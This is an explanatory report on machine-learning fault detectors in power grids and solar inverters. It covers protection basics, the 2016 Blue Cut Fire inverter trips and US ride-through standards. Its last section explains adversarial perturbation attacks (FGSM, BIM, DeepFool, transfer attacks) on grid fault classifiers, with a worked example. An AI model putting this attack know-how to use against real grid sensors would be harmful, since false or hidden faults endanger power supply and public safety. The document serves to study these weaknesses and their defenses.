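# Cybersecurity and reliability of machine-learning fault detectors in power and solar systems

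## How power systems detect faults and what changes when the detector is learned

Power grids and solar plants have automatic fault detectors, which are devices and programs that use electrical measurements to detect whether a line, cable or panel has failed, so that a switch can disconnect it or a crew can repair it. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these detectors. Researchers and manufacturers now also propose detectors based on machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to recorded or simulated examples. A learned detector can pick up faults that written rules miss, but it can also fail in ways that are harder to foresee, because a sensor breaks, the grid no longer resembles the examples, or somebody has tampered with the data. Its mistakes can disconnect working equipment or leave a dangerous fault in place.

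### From a short circuit to an open breaker

In power system protection, a fault is an abnormal electrical condition such as failed insulation or an unintended path for current. The typical case is a short circuit, in which current flows from one conductor to another, or to the ground, and bypasses the customers it should supply. The resulting very high current produces heat and mechanical force that can wreck equipment. If nothing isolates the affected part, the failure can spread (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025, *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*).

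When a branch touches one of the three conductors of a transmission line, the current in that conductor jumps and its voltage sags. Instrument transformers at each end of the line scale both down to a level that electronics can handle and feed them to a protective relay, a device that determines from these measurements whether to open a circuit breaker. The relay samples the waveforms, calculates their magnitude over roughly one cycle (20 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid) and compares the results with set limits. If the results fall outside them, the relay sends a trip signal that opens the breaker, a switch able to interrupt fault current.

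Many lines are then reconnected automatically. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from the relaying committee of the engineering society IEEE, describes how the breakers at both ends usually respond to a fault on one conductor. They open that conductor alone, typically for less than a second, and then close it again. In most cases the fault has gone by then. If the branch is still there, the relay trips the line without reclosing it, and a crew goes out. A slower kind of detector helps the crew by analyzing recorded waveforms and reporting what has probably failed.

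Solar arrays have faults of their own. Panels in series form a string, which delivers direct current, and an inverter converts the output of many strings to the grid's alternating current. A ground fault occurs when a damaged cable exposes its conductor and current leaks to the metal frame or the earth. A line-to-line fault connects two points of the array that should stay at different voltages. In a common variant, described in TÜV Rheinland and Huawei's *C&I PV System Safety White Paper*, an installer connects one string the wrong way round and neighbouring strings drive current through it until the panels burn. An arc is a discharge across a small gap, for instance at a loose connector. The white paper attributes more than 60% of fires in solar plants to arcs, a figure to read with some care because Huawei sells arc detectors. The shadow of a chimney lowers a string's current much as some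 faults do, so a detector has to distinguish shading from electrical faults.

Fuses and other simple overcurrent devices are poor at detecting several of these faults. A short-circuited string of solar panels produces only slightly more current than it delivers in full sun, and an arc in a loose connector carries no more than the normal current.

### Four outcomes, two kinds of error

Whatever the equipment, a detector's decision has four possible outcomes.

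| | Fault on the protected equipment | No fault there |
|---|---|---|
| Detector signals a trip | Correct trip: the breaker isolates the fault and the rest of the grid keeps running | False trip: healthy equipment goes out of service |
| Detector gives no signal | Missed trip: the fault persists until slower backup protection clears a wider area | Correct restraint: supply continues |

Dependability is a protection system's ability to act on every fault it should, so a missed trip is a failure of dependability. Protection security, which is unrelated to cybersecurity, is the system's ability to avoid false trips. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A relay with more protection security tends to respond more slowly or miss weak faults, as PSRC notes, while a faster relay tends to trip falsely more often.

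When a relay fails to trip, relays farther away have to clear the fault. They wait so that the nearer relay can act first, and they open breakers on the far side of healthy lines. This is why WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, rates failures to trip and slow trips during a fault as more severe than unnecessary trips. It counted six of these more severe misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, more than in a typical quarter. Unnecessary trips are much more common. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of reports to the North American reliability regulator NERC, found them to be by far the leading category of misoperation.

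A false trip is usually the milder event because grid planners keep enough margin to lose any single line, but sometimes the margin they count on isn't there. On 15 August 2023, an error in the protection logic of a 500 kV line in Brazil tripped it while the north-east of the country was exporting power close to its limit. Ricardo Abboud of the relay maker SEL describes what followed in ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026). Voltage in the region fell, and 530 milliseconds later a scheme for splitting an unstable grid opened four more 500 kV lines. More lines tripped, frequency dropped, and automatic load shedding cut off 31% of the country's demand. The Brazilian grid operator attributed the fall in voltage to wind and solar plants that performed far worse than predicted by the mathematical models their owners had supplied. WECC's ranking therefore holds under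 ordinary conditions, but the severity of a false trip depends on the state of the grid.

### What a written rule offers

Under the simplest rule, a relay trips if the current exceeds a fixed threshold for a set time. Solar equipment uses similar rules. To detect ground faults, Huawei's inverters measure voltage and current. If the values are outside the allowed range, the inverters disconnect from the grid, shut down and send an alarm to the owner's app.

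Anyone who reads such a rule can tell in advance that it will miss faults that stay below the threshold. A technician can inject a current just below the threshold and then one just above it to check whether the relay behaves as specified. Trust in protection equipment has grown out of tests like this. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) points out that manufacturers submit relays to standardised type tests against explicit requirements, with dedicated test tools and outside assessors, while learned methods have no established basis for testing, auditing or certification.

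Conventional protection still misoperates. WECC put its misoperation rate for the last quarter of 2025 at 4.3%, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for a neighbouring region in 2024. Incorrect settings are the most common cause both at WECC and at ReliabilityFirst, the equivalent body for another part of the United States. Engineers enter these settings as numbers, so another engineer can find a wrong one.

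The bigger difficulty is that the grid has changed since the rules were designed. A conventional generator feeds a surge of several times its normal current into a nearby short circuit, and many relay thresholds depend on that surge. An inverter's electronics hold its current close to the normal level, so fault currents in grids with much solar and wind generation are often lower and less predictable, and may fall below the threshold meant to detect them. Relays can also mistake a fast power swing for a short circuit. This was a risk during the Brazilian cascade, when power moved back and forth between regions faster than some relays' logic allowed for.

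Abboud's remedy for that last problem was another written rule, which tracks how fast the measured impedance changes (SEL sells a relay that uses it). Problems with the old rules are a reason to look for better rules, whether written or learned, but papers on learned protection tend to go straight from those problems to the need for machine learning. The case for learning is stronger where nobody can describe the physics well enough to derive a rule.

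The standard example is a broken wire lying on dry ground or ice, which may draw almost no current yet can electrocute a passer-by or start a wildfire. PSRC describes a 1991 project at New York State Electric & Gas in which engineers trained a neural network, a model made of many simple interconnected units, on more than 300 sets of field data to recognise such faults.

### How a detector learns, and why it is a black box

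Training uses examples with known answers. The model predicts an answer from each example's measurements, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the predictions closer to the known answers. The result is a classifier, a function that sorts new measurements into classes such as "fault" and "no fault". Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, distinguish this approach from ordinary engineering by its starting point, which is sampled data rather than scientific equations.

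Many models work on features, which are quantities that a program first computes from the raw waveform. The choice of features can determine whether the detector works. In the New York project, the network's output for a wire on ice hardly differed from its output for a healthy line until the engineers supplied the current's rate of change in addition to the current. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, give one of their models 304 features from 48 voltage and current channels, including peak values, averages and the share of high-frequency energy. Another of their models takes the raw samples, 128 per channel in each 20-millisecond window, and learns its own features.

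Either way, the model outputs a fault probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers a trip. Oelhaf and colleagues choose the threshold τ that gives the fewest missed trips while keeping the false-trip rate at or below α = 0.001, or one window in a thousand. Choosing τ therefore involves the same trade-off between dependability and protection security as setting a conventional relay.

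PSRC also observes that practically every relay is already a classifier. It computes a feature, such as current or impedance, and compares it with a threshold that engineers have set using physics and experience. With machine learning, an algorithm learns the pattern that identifies a fault. That pattern may be more complex, and it often has no direct relation to any physical quantity.

A learned detector is a black box in the sense that its owner cannot readily tell why it classified one waveform as a fault and not another, or predict where it will stop working. This is true even though the owner can inspect every weight, observe every output and repeat any decision exactly. Conventional relays also meet faults they cannot handle, but, in PSRC's judgement, they fail "predictably", while learned methods tend to do badly on signatures absent from their training.

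Faults are rare, so it is hard to collect training data that covers every fault signature. PSRC cites about 2,000 transmission-line faults through 2020 on about 620,000 kilometres of Chinese high-voltage line, which it calculates as one fault a year for every 310 kilometres. No single line has enough faults to train a detector, so researchers simulate them. Of the 119 studies in the 2025 scoping review, only 16% used any real-world data.

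Because faults are rare, accuracy figures can also be misleading. PSRC warns that a learned scheme with a 99.9% success rate, deployed across the thousands of protected networks in a major grid, would produce dozens of wrong operations or failures to operate every day. That success rate isn't directly comparable with conventional misoperation rates of 4 to 6%, which are a share of the occasions on which protection operated or should have, and exclude all the times a relay correctly did nothing. A learned detector that makes a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, the pace in the 2026 assessment, makes about 35 million a day, nearly all of them when there is no fault.

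### Advising, checking and commanding

How much this matters depends on what the detector's output is connected to. The detector may advise staff, who then decide. It may check another device's decision and either hold it back or let it through. Or it may command the breaker or inverter directly.

On power grids, the established use of learned fault detectors is to advise staff. *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026), an assessment by Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory that uses "SI" to mean AI, puts the technology at level 7 on a nine-level readiness scale because utilities have run pilots and built their own systems, but commercial adoption remains limited. INL expects such tools mainly to monitor passively for the next few years, while existing protection continues to handle severe faults independently. Its example is AWARE, a system at Southern California Edison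 that looks for small waveform anomalies to predict equipment failures. The protection team at San Diego Gas & Electric described similar predictive work in DISTRIBUTECH's *From Protection to Prediction* (2026). ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the Texas grid operator's current uses as forecasting and detecting odd market prices, not fault detection. If an advisory detector is wrong, a crew makes a needless trip or the utility loses an early warning, but the relays work as before.

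The checking role exists in at least one commercial relay function, which PSRC documented in 2023. After a breaker opens one conductor of a line, the two live conductors beside it can keep a weak "secondary" arc burning at the fault. Closing the breaker before the arc dies restores the fault and leads to a final trip, so the function uses the voltage on the open conductor to determine whether the arc has died. It combines several weighted criteria, one of which is a neural network trained on simulations and on fault records from customers around the world. PSRC's example network has nine neurons. If the network misses an arc, the other criteria may still catch it, and the worst likely result is an unsuccessful reclosure.

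Learned detectors that command equipment directly are still a research topic on transmission and distribution grids, though the situation is different for rooftop solar. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) project *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning (Netzschutz-KI)* studies learned agents that would coordinate with one another to clear faults. INL finds no regulation that forbids learned methods on the US grid, but says that autonomous tripping would require significantly more evidence and testing.

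Some solar inverters already ship with learned detectors that can shut them down. Huawei's arc-fault circuit interrupter feeds the electrical signal from the solar strings to a neural network and shuts the inverter down within 0.5 seconds if the network detects an arc. Huawei says it uses a learned detector because fixed rules confuse arcs with background noise, and long cables and high currents further weaken the arc's signature. According to Huawei's *AFCI whitepaper*, 25,000 inverters with its intelligent arc detection had been shipped to 54 countries by May 2020. The inverter maker GoodWe advertises an AI-based interrupter with the same shutdown time. The chipmaker NXP offers manufacturers a complete workflow for training and installing such a detector, described in its *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter (AFCI) Solution Application*.

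Most of this information comes from the sellers. It establishes that the detectors do command trips, but it is weak evidence of how often they err in service. A single false trip loses the output of one inverter, while a missed fault may destroy a roof. If thousands of inverters run the same model and meet the same unfamiliar signal at the same moment, they could all err together.

### How a learned detector can go wrong

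Research on accidental failure and research on attack have grown up somewhat apart; the 2025 scoping review, for one, left out studies of intrusion and falsified data. To the detector the difference is invisible, since an accident and an attack can both reach it as the same wrong numbers. Its performance can degrade by the following routes:

- **Bad or missing sensors.** A noisy, broken or absent measurement gives the model an input unlike those it learned from, and *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) makes tolerance of such inputs a condition of practical use.
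- **Distribution shift.** The grid in service comes to differ from the training data, for example when solar generation joins a feeder that had none, which by INL's account may call for retraining.
- **Software faults.** A design error can surface without warning, and a backup device with identical software offers no protection against it, because both will fail together.
- **Altered measurements.** An attacker who replaces or changes readings on their way to the detector can provoke a false trip or hide a real fault, sometimes with a change too small for staff to notice.
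- **Corrupted training data.** Planted or wrongly labelled examples can teach the model a wrong rule before it enters service, although Oelhaf and colleagues consider this less relevant in secured environments, where direct manipulation of sensor data is often more effective.

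## The 2016 Blue Cut Fire: solar inverters that misread the grid together

Large groups of solar inverters have already misread the grid in the same way at the same moment, without any machine learning. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California short-circuited a transmission line, and solar plants across the region cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The fullest account is NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), written by a joint NERC and WECC task force.

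### One line fault, 1,178 megawatts

The Blue Cut fire started at 10:36 a.m. in the Cajon Pass and moved quickly towards a corridor of five high-voltage lines. By the end of the day it had caused 15 line faults. Breakers cleared all 15 normally, but solar plants reduced their output after four of the faults, by 1,178, 234, 311 and 30 MW.

The 1,178 MW loss came at 11:45 a.m., when two conductors of a 500 kV line short-circuited. Breakers isolated the line in 2.49 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, without cutting off any solar plant. The plants stopped producing because of how their inverters responded to the disturbance. The utility's monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds, so the true loss may have been larger.

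Frequency on the western grid dipped to 59.867 Hz and took about seven minutes to recover. About two thirds of the lost output returned within five minutes. The frequency stayed well above the level at which automatic load shedding begins, but the dip concerned CAISO, California's grid operator. Operators size their reserves to cover the largest single loss they plan for, and a line fault that takes out many plants at once can cause a larger one.

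### How a 60 Hz grid read as 57 Hz

An inverter has to keep its current in step with the grid's voltage, which completes 60 cycles a second in North America. It does this with a phase-locked loop, a control that compares an internal wave with the measured voltage and speeds the internal wave up or slows it down until the two line up. The inverter also uses the speed of the internal wave as its measurement of the grid's frequency.

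A short circuit between two conductors pulls their voltages towards each other and abruptly shifts the waves in time, which engineers call a phase jump. The grid's frequency barely changes, but the loop must briefly speed up or slow down to match the shifted wave, and its frequency reading changes as it does so.

A 57 Hz wave falls behind a 60 Hz wave by three cycles every second, or 0.03 of a cycle (about 11 degrees) in 10 milliseconds. If a phase jump sets a 60 Hz wave back by just 11 degrees in that time, an inverter that looks only at those 10 milliseconds cannot distinguish the jump from a grid running at 57 Hz.

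Some inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at or below 57 Hz. NERC attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that computed a frequency below the limit, tripped, and stayed off for about five minutes. Manufacturers checked this explanation by playing waveforms from fault recorders at transmission substations back into their inverters. In one model, the frequency reading fell very close to 57 Hz.

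The setting came from a misunderstanding of PRC-024-2, NERC's standard for generator protection settings, which had taken effect only that June. A table in the standard gives "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz on the western grid, and many manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters must trip at once. The task force recommended rewording the standard to make clear that a generator may trip at 57 Hz if it needs to protect its equipment, but does not have to.

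About 450 MW more was lost for a different reason. Most inverters then in service stopped injecting current whenever the voltage fell below 90% of its nominal value or rose above 110%. This is called momentary cessation, and the inverter stays connected and resumes when the voltage recovers. These inverters correctly measured that the voltage had fallen below the limit, but the rule they followed was bad for the grid. They took about two minutes to return to their earlier output.

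A further 100 MW tripped on the direct-current side, where overcurrent protection operated just after the inverters had begun momentary cessation. The manufacturers had not found out why by the time of the report. (The three figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than 1,178 MW.)

### One rule, many copies

All of these inverters used conventional algorithms that calculated frequency and applied fixed limits and timers. Nobody had attacked them, unlike the Polish wind and solar sites hit in December 2025. The event was a common-mode failure, in which many devices fail at once because they share a flaw. A wrong setting in an inverter model can trip every plant that uses the model if the same disturbance reaches them all, whereas a wrong setting in a single relay usually trips only one line.

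Large solar plants in Southern California stood close together because developers tend to build them where sunshine, land and transmission lines are available. Their inverters came from more than one manufacturer, but many manufacturers had taken their default settings from IEEE 1547, a standard originally meant for generators under 10 MW on local distribution networks. US electrical rules nevertheless required the owners of large plants to install inverters certified to it. The standard favoured disconnecting over staying on because one of its main concerns was islanding, in which a solar system keeps a disconnected piece of the network live.

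WECC and the utility Southern California Edison simulated how much worse such an event could get. To model a worst case, they gave every solar plant in the study area the same settings. In WECC's simulation, a severe fault pushed the voltage below 90% of normal at plants producing about 7,200 MW. If all of them tripped, frequency fell to around 59.37 Hz, low enough for the grid to start cutting off customers automatically. If they instead paused and ramped back up over ten seconds, frequency stayed above that level. Lowering the voltage limit from 90% to 75% reduced the affected output by almost 1,800 MW, to 5,421 MW.

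NERC considered the mass trip highly unlikely because inverters do not generally trip at 90% voltage. The utility's own simulation also produced a milder result, with 5,563 MW tripping and frequency falling no lower than 59.62 Hz.

### Remedies and later events

The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed with CAISO to add a delay of five seconds before a low-frequency trip and two seconds before a high-frequency one. These delays effectively prevent phase jumps from causing frequency trips. For a reading to stay at 57 Hz for five seconds, the wave would have to fall 15 full cycles behind a 60 Hz wave, whereas a phase jump shifts it by less than one cycle.

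Momentary cessation was harder to remove. NERC recommended that inverters unable to avoid it restore their output within five seconds. At least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when voltage fell below 90% of nominal.

Similar losses continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers one during another California wildfire. NERC (2021) and ERCOT (2022) describe two events near Odessa, Texas, and CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) covers four more in the West.

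| Date | Event | Output lost at solar, wind and battery plants |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | Blue Cut Fire, California | 1,178 MW |
| 9 October 2017 | Canyon 2 Fire, California | about 900 MW |
| 9 May 2021 | Odessa, Texas | over 1,100 MW |
| 4 June 2022 | Odessa, Texas | 1,709 MW |
| 25 March 2024 | Vincent substation, California | 1,046 MW |
| 12 May 2024 | Red Butte line, PacifiCorp's eastern area | 532 MW |
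| 20 May 2024 | Windhub substation, California | 698 MW |
| 15 June 2024 | Post Fire, California | 934 MW |

The first Odessa event affected plants up to 200 miles from the fault. Phase-locked loops were again the largest single cause, but this time they lost synchronism with the grid at two large plants, which cut output by 389 MW. TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report*, a consultancy's summary, traces this problem to one manufacturer. A year later, a surge arrester failed in the same area. Breakers cleared the fault within three cycles, but 14 solar sites cut their output. According to E&E News' *Why solar ‘tripping’ is a grid threat for renewables*, nine of the solar units involved had also failed in 2021. Conventional plants lost another 851 MW, and frequency in Texas fell to 59.7 Hz.

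ERCOT also broke down the solar losses by inverter manufacturer. One company's equipment accounted for 62% of the megawatts lost in 2021 and 65% in 2022. A fault specific to that make recurred at separate sites a year apart, which is good evidence of a shared flaw that nobody had fixed, although a large market share could explain part of those percentages.

The problem persisted partly because no one was required to fix it. For some of the causes found in 2022, the manufacturer said it would make changes only at plants whose owners asked. CAISO, NERC, and WECC also cite a 2023 finding that owners had set fewer than a third of the reported inverter settings to match what the equipment could withstand. In one of the 2024 events, plants tripped because a firmware update had restored old settings that they had already corrected. The longer delays addressed the error that investigators found in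 2016 but left the wider fleet vulnerable to similar errors.

The pattern also occurs outside solar plants. Two Californian battery events in 2022 mostly involved inverters from companies that also make solar inverters, and NERC warned that batteries may have the same systemic problems. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped 3 GW of load from the PJM grid in the eastern United States within seconds in 2026.

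### Would learned detectors fail together?

Inverters that run the same learned model also share the gaps in its training data, such as a lack of phase jumps. Models from different companies might share gaps too if they are trained on the same public data or simulator, much as manufacturers in 2016 shared a standard. A vendor's update could also replace a sound model with a flawed one across a whole fleet. In the 2024 firmware case, an update undid a correction in a conventional product.

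The analogy is weaker for the learned detectors that already command inverters. The inverters in the Blue Cut event all monitored grid voltage, so a single fault affected them all at once. Arc detectors such as Huawei's monitor the direct-current side, where the signals depend largely on each site's cables, panels and connectors. A shared flaw in these detectors is more likely to cause scattered errors over months than a sudden regional loss. A grid fault could still cause a sudden loss, since about 100 MW of the 2016 loss came from direct-current protection that operated after a fault on the grid.

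A learned detector would be harder to correct. In 2016, engineers replayed the waveforms to find the frequency the inverters had calculated, compared it with the true frequency and with a single limit in the settings, and then changed a timer. Replaying waveforms through a learned detector would also show that it trips when it shouldn't, but a black box has no such physical quantity to check. Engineers would probably have to add training examples, retrain the model and check that the new weights hadn't made its other decisions worse.

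They could instead leave the model unchanged and delay its output, as in 2016, but only where the equipment can tolerate a delay. Five seconds is acceptable for frequency protection but too long for a transmission-line relay or an arc detector that has to shut down an inverter within half a second.

All of this is a prediction, because investigators attributed these events to settings, firmware and conventional controls. The events show how a shared rule can fail across a fleet, but not how often a shared learned model would.

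### Ride-through rules in 2026

Ride-through means a plant stays connected and operating through a disturbance in voltage or frequency. In October 2023 FERC, the US federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to require ride-through of inverter-based plants, and said the industry had known of the problem since at least 2016. FERC approved the resulting standard, PRC-029-1, in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025).

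PRC-029-1 governs how a plant behaves, whereas the older standard governed protection settings. It specifies how long a plant must keep running at each level of voltage and frequency, requires the plant to withstand up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds, and restricts momentary cessation. Because the requirement applies to behaviour, an owner could not excuse a false trip by blaming the algorithm that caused it, whether or not the algorithm used machine learning.

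The standard took effect on 1 October 2026 for plants that belong to the bulk electric system, and smaller registered plants follow on 1 January 2027. Changing the whole fleet will take longer. Owners of existing plants have until 1 October 2027 to apply for exemptions from the parts of the standard their hardware cannot meet, and these exemptions last until they replace the hardware. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) adds that regulators may use discretion in enforcing the design requirements, because qualified manufacturers and vendors are in short supply.

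A revision, PRC-029-2, would extend a limited exemption to projects whose developers had finalized their hardware designs before the rules existed. It passed its final ballot on 7 August, according to Henry's *August 2026 NERC Update* (2026). FERC has asked NERC to assess how the exemptions under PRC-029-1 affect reliability, but the assessment is not due until around April 2029, 18 months after the application period ends.

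Two companion standards should make the next failure easier to diagnose. According to pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026), PRC-028-1 requires plants to record faults at 64 or more samples per cycle, which would give engineers on-site waveforms to replay. PRC-030-1 requires owners to deal with unexpected losses of output. PRC-028-1 covers plants of at least 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) connected at 60 kV or above, which leaves out the rooftop systems where machine-learning arc detectors already shut inverters down.

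## Small changes to measurements that mislead grid fault classifiers

In the Blue Cut event, inverters misread a real disturbance caused by a short circuit. A learned classifier can also fail when someone slightly alters measurements it would otherwise classify correctly, choosing the change to exploit the model's weights. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. Much of the early work was on image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Power engineers later adopted the methods, and in 2022 two teams tried them on models that classify faults and other grid disturbances.

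### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of measurements and x′ is the altered list. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss L would rise as each measurement increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every measurement moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

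An example classifier has three inputs with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and reports a fault when the weighted sum is above zero. A fault that produces the inputs (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.30, so the classifier correctly reports it. To hide the fault, FGSM lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by ε. With ε = 0.1, the inputs become (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), the score drops to −0.05, and the classifier reports no fault. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.

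Random noise of the same size is much less likely to change the answer. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations lowers the score by the full 0.35. The next worst lowers it by 0.25, which leaves the score at 0.05 and the answer unchanged.

FGSM's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs of equal weight, FGSM adds up n small pushes in the same direction, whereas random pushes mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about √n. FGSM is therefore about seven times as effective as noise for 48 inputs and over 240 times as effective for 59,000, roughly the input sizes in the two experiments below.

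When its inputs change only slightly, a neural network's output changes almost as a weighted sum would, so one gradient calculation usually shows how to change the inputs to mislead it. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and keeps the total change within ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Any of these attacks can be untargeted, seeking any wrong answer, or targeted, seeking a particular one.

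### A simulated feeder

In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods on the IEEE 13-node feeder, a standard model of a small distribution network. They simulated 11 types of short circuit in four zones, with 22 values of fault resistance and voltage measurements at four places, for a total of 3,872 samples. They computed 48 features from the waveforms and trained a small neural network to identify the fault's zone, its type, or both.

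Every sample contained a fault, so this model's task never included deciding whether to trip a breaker. Its errors would mislead people. In the paper's example, a repair crew drives to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2.

The table gives accuracy under untargeted attacks at ε = 0.04. The attacked accuracies in the bottom row are calculated from percentage losses in the paper.

| Task | Guessing | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
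|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault zone (4 classes) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Fault type (11 classes) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Zone and type (44 classes) | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Random noise of the same level reduced performance far less on all three tasks. Under BIM, the model identified zones and fault types less often than random guessing would, a result that noise alone would be very unlikely to cause.

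Even before the attack, however, the model got more than half of all fault types wrong on clean, simulated data, so it was far from fit for use. Many of its correct answers were probably marginal, and a small change to the measurements could overturn them. The experiment shows that the attack works on this network, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained classifier would perform.

The paper also contradicts itself on fault-type accuracy under BIM attacks. It first gives 0.05 for the untargeted attack, but a few lines later gives 0.05 for the targeted attack and 0.21 for the untargeted one. The first version is right, because the 756% loss listed for untargeted BIM corresponds to an accuracy of 0.05. Targeted attacks generally lowered accuracy less than untargeted ones, and the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack barely worked (zone accuracy stayed at 0.63). Accuracy is an odd way to measure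 a targeted attack, because it doesn't show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

Ardito and colleagues' conclusion that attacks get stronger as the task gets harder depends on how they measure the loss. They divide the drop in accuracy by the accuracy that remains, which inflates the result when little remains. In percentage points, the basic iterative method (BIM) lowered the model's accuracy by 55 points on fault zones, 40 on fault types and 42 on the joint task, so accuracy fell most on the easiest task.

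### Recordings from two real grids

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu (2022) used recordings from phasor measurement units (PMUs), time-synchronised sensors that in this case reported 30 times a second. They had 1,147 labelled samples from the Eastern Interconnection, the grid of the eastern United States, and 1,204 from the Western. Each 12-second sample combined power, voltage and frequency from 179 sensors in the East or 41 in the West. The classifiers were versions of ResNet-50, a large network designed for images, and sorted samples into line faults and other voltage events, generator events, oscillations and normal operation.

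With FGSM at ε = 0.1, the accuracy of all four versions fell below 50%. For comparison, a program that always answered "line event" would be right about 72% of the time on the Eastern samples, because 825 of the 1,147 are line events.

An ε of 0.1 evidently shifts every reading by a tenth of the typical reading's size. The paper illustrates a perturbation on a sample whose norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is 242.98. This is also the square root of 59,040, the number of values in a Western sample, so the team had apparently rescaled the readings to a typical size of 1.

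Much smaller changes misled the classifier when the team used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output. In the paper's example, a perturbation with a norm of 0.53, or 0.2% of the sample's norm, made the classifier label normal operation a "generator event" with 68% confidence. The perturbations DeepFool found averaged between 1.0% and 3.9% of the signal's norm, depending on the grid and the version of the classifier.

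On the Western data, a false alarm was easier to cause in this classifier than a missed voltage event. A targeted attack needed an average norm of only 3.93 to make normal operation pass for a voltage event, but 9.05 to make a voltage event pass for normal operation. Cheng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a voltage event usually contains one or more sharp jumps, which are hard to disguise with a small signal.

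### How much the attacker has to know

Both teams assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including the weights needed to calculate the gradient. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, defend the white-box assumption as a way for grid operators to study the worst case. That is a good reason to use it in a safety test, but the results don't show how likely an attack is.

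*QSTAformer* (2025), a study of models that assess voltage stability, leaves out black-box attacks because they need many queries, which makes them slow and easier to detect. This may underestimate them. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), Hoque, Sharif and colleagues attacked a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It detects cyberattacks from grid measurements and network traffic. A random forest has no gradient to calculate, but a random search that queried the detector lowered its macro-F1 score from 0.96 to 0.79. Macro-F1 averages over the classes and counts both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

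A transferred attack did almost as well, with a score of 0.80. The attacker calculates the perturbation on a substitute neural network and applies it to the real detector. This works because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. Keeping the weights secret is therefore only a partial defence, and limiting queries does not help if the attacker makes none. When the attacker adapted the perturbations to the real detector's decisions, the score fell to 0.67.

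### Physical law and bad-data checks

A more serious objection is that all these attackers could write any numbers they liked. Ardito and colleagues altered the 48 computed features without showing that any real voltage waveform could produce them. Cheng and colleagues changed every reading from every sensor. FGSM may raise one frequency reading and lower the next, a thirtieth of a second later, while doing the opposite at a neighbouring substation. Real grids don't behave like that, and an attacker would need to control dozens of data streams to fake such readings.

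Control rooms already check for impossible combinations of measurements. If meters show 100 MW flowing into a substation and 80 MW flowing out, with no customer connected there, at least one meter is wrong. Software called a state estimator applies the same kind of check across the whole grid. It finds the voltages ŝ that best fit all the measurements z, calculates the measurements h(ŝ) that those voltages should produce, and raises an alarm if the mismatch r = ‖z − h(ŝ)‖ exceeds a set limit.

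This check is effective against crude attacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by an IEEE task force, compares FGSM on images with FGSM on learned detectors of false grid data. A slightly stronger perturbation quickly succeeds on images and remains invisible, but on grid data the mismatch crosses the alarm limit before the attack succeeds often enough to be useful. The task force concludes that methods taken straight from image recognition don't work well on grid data.

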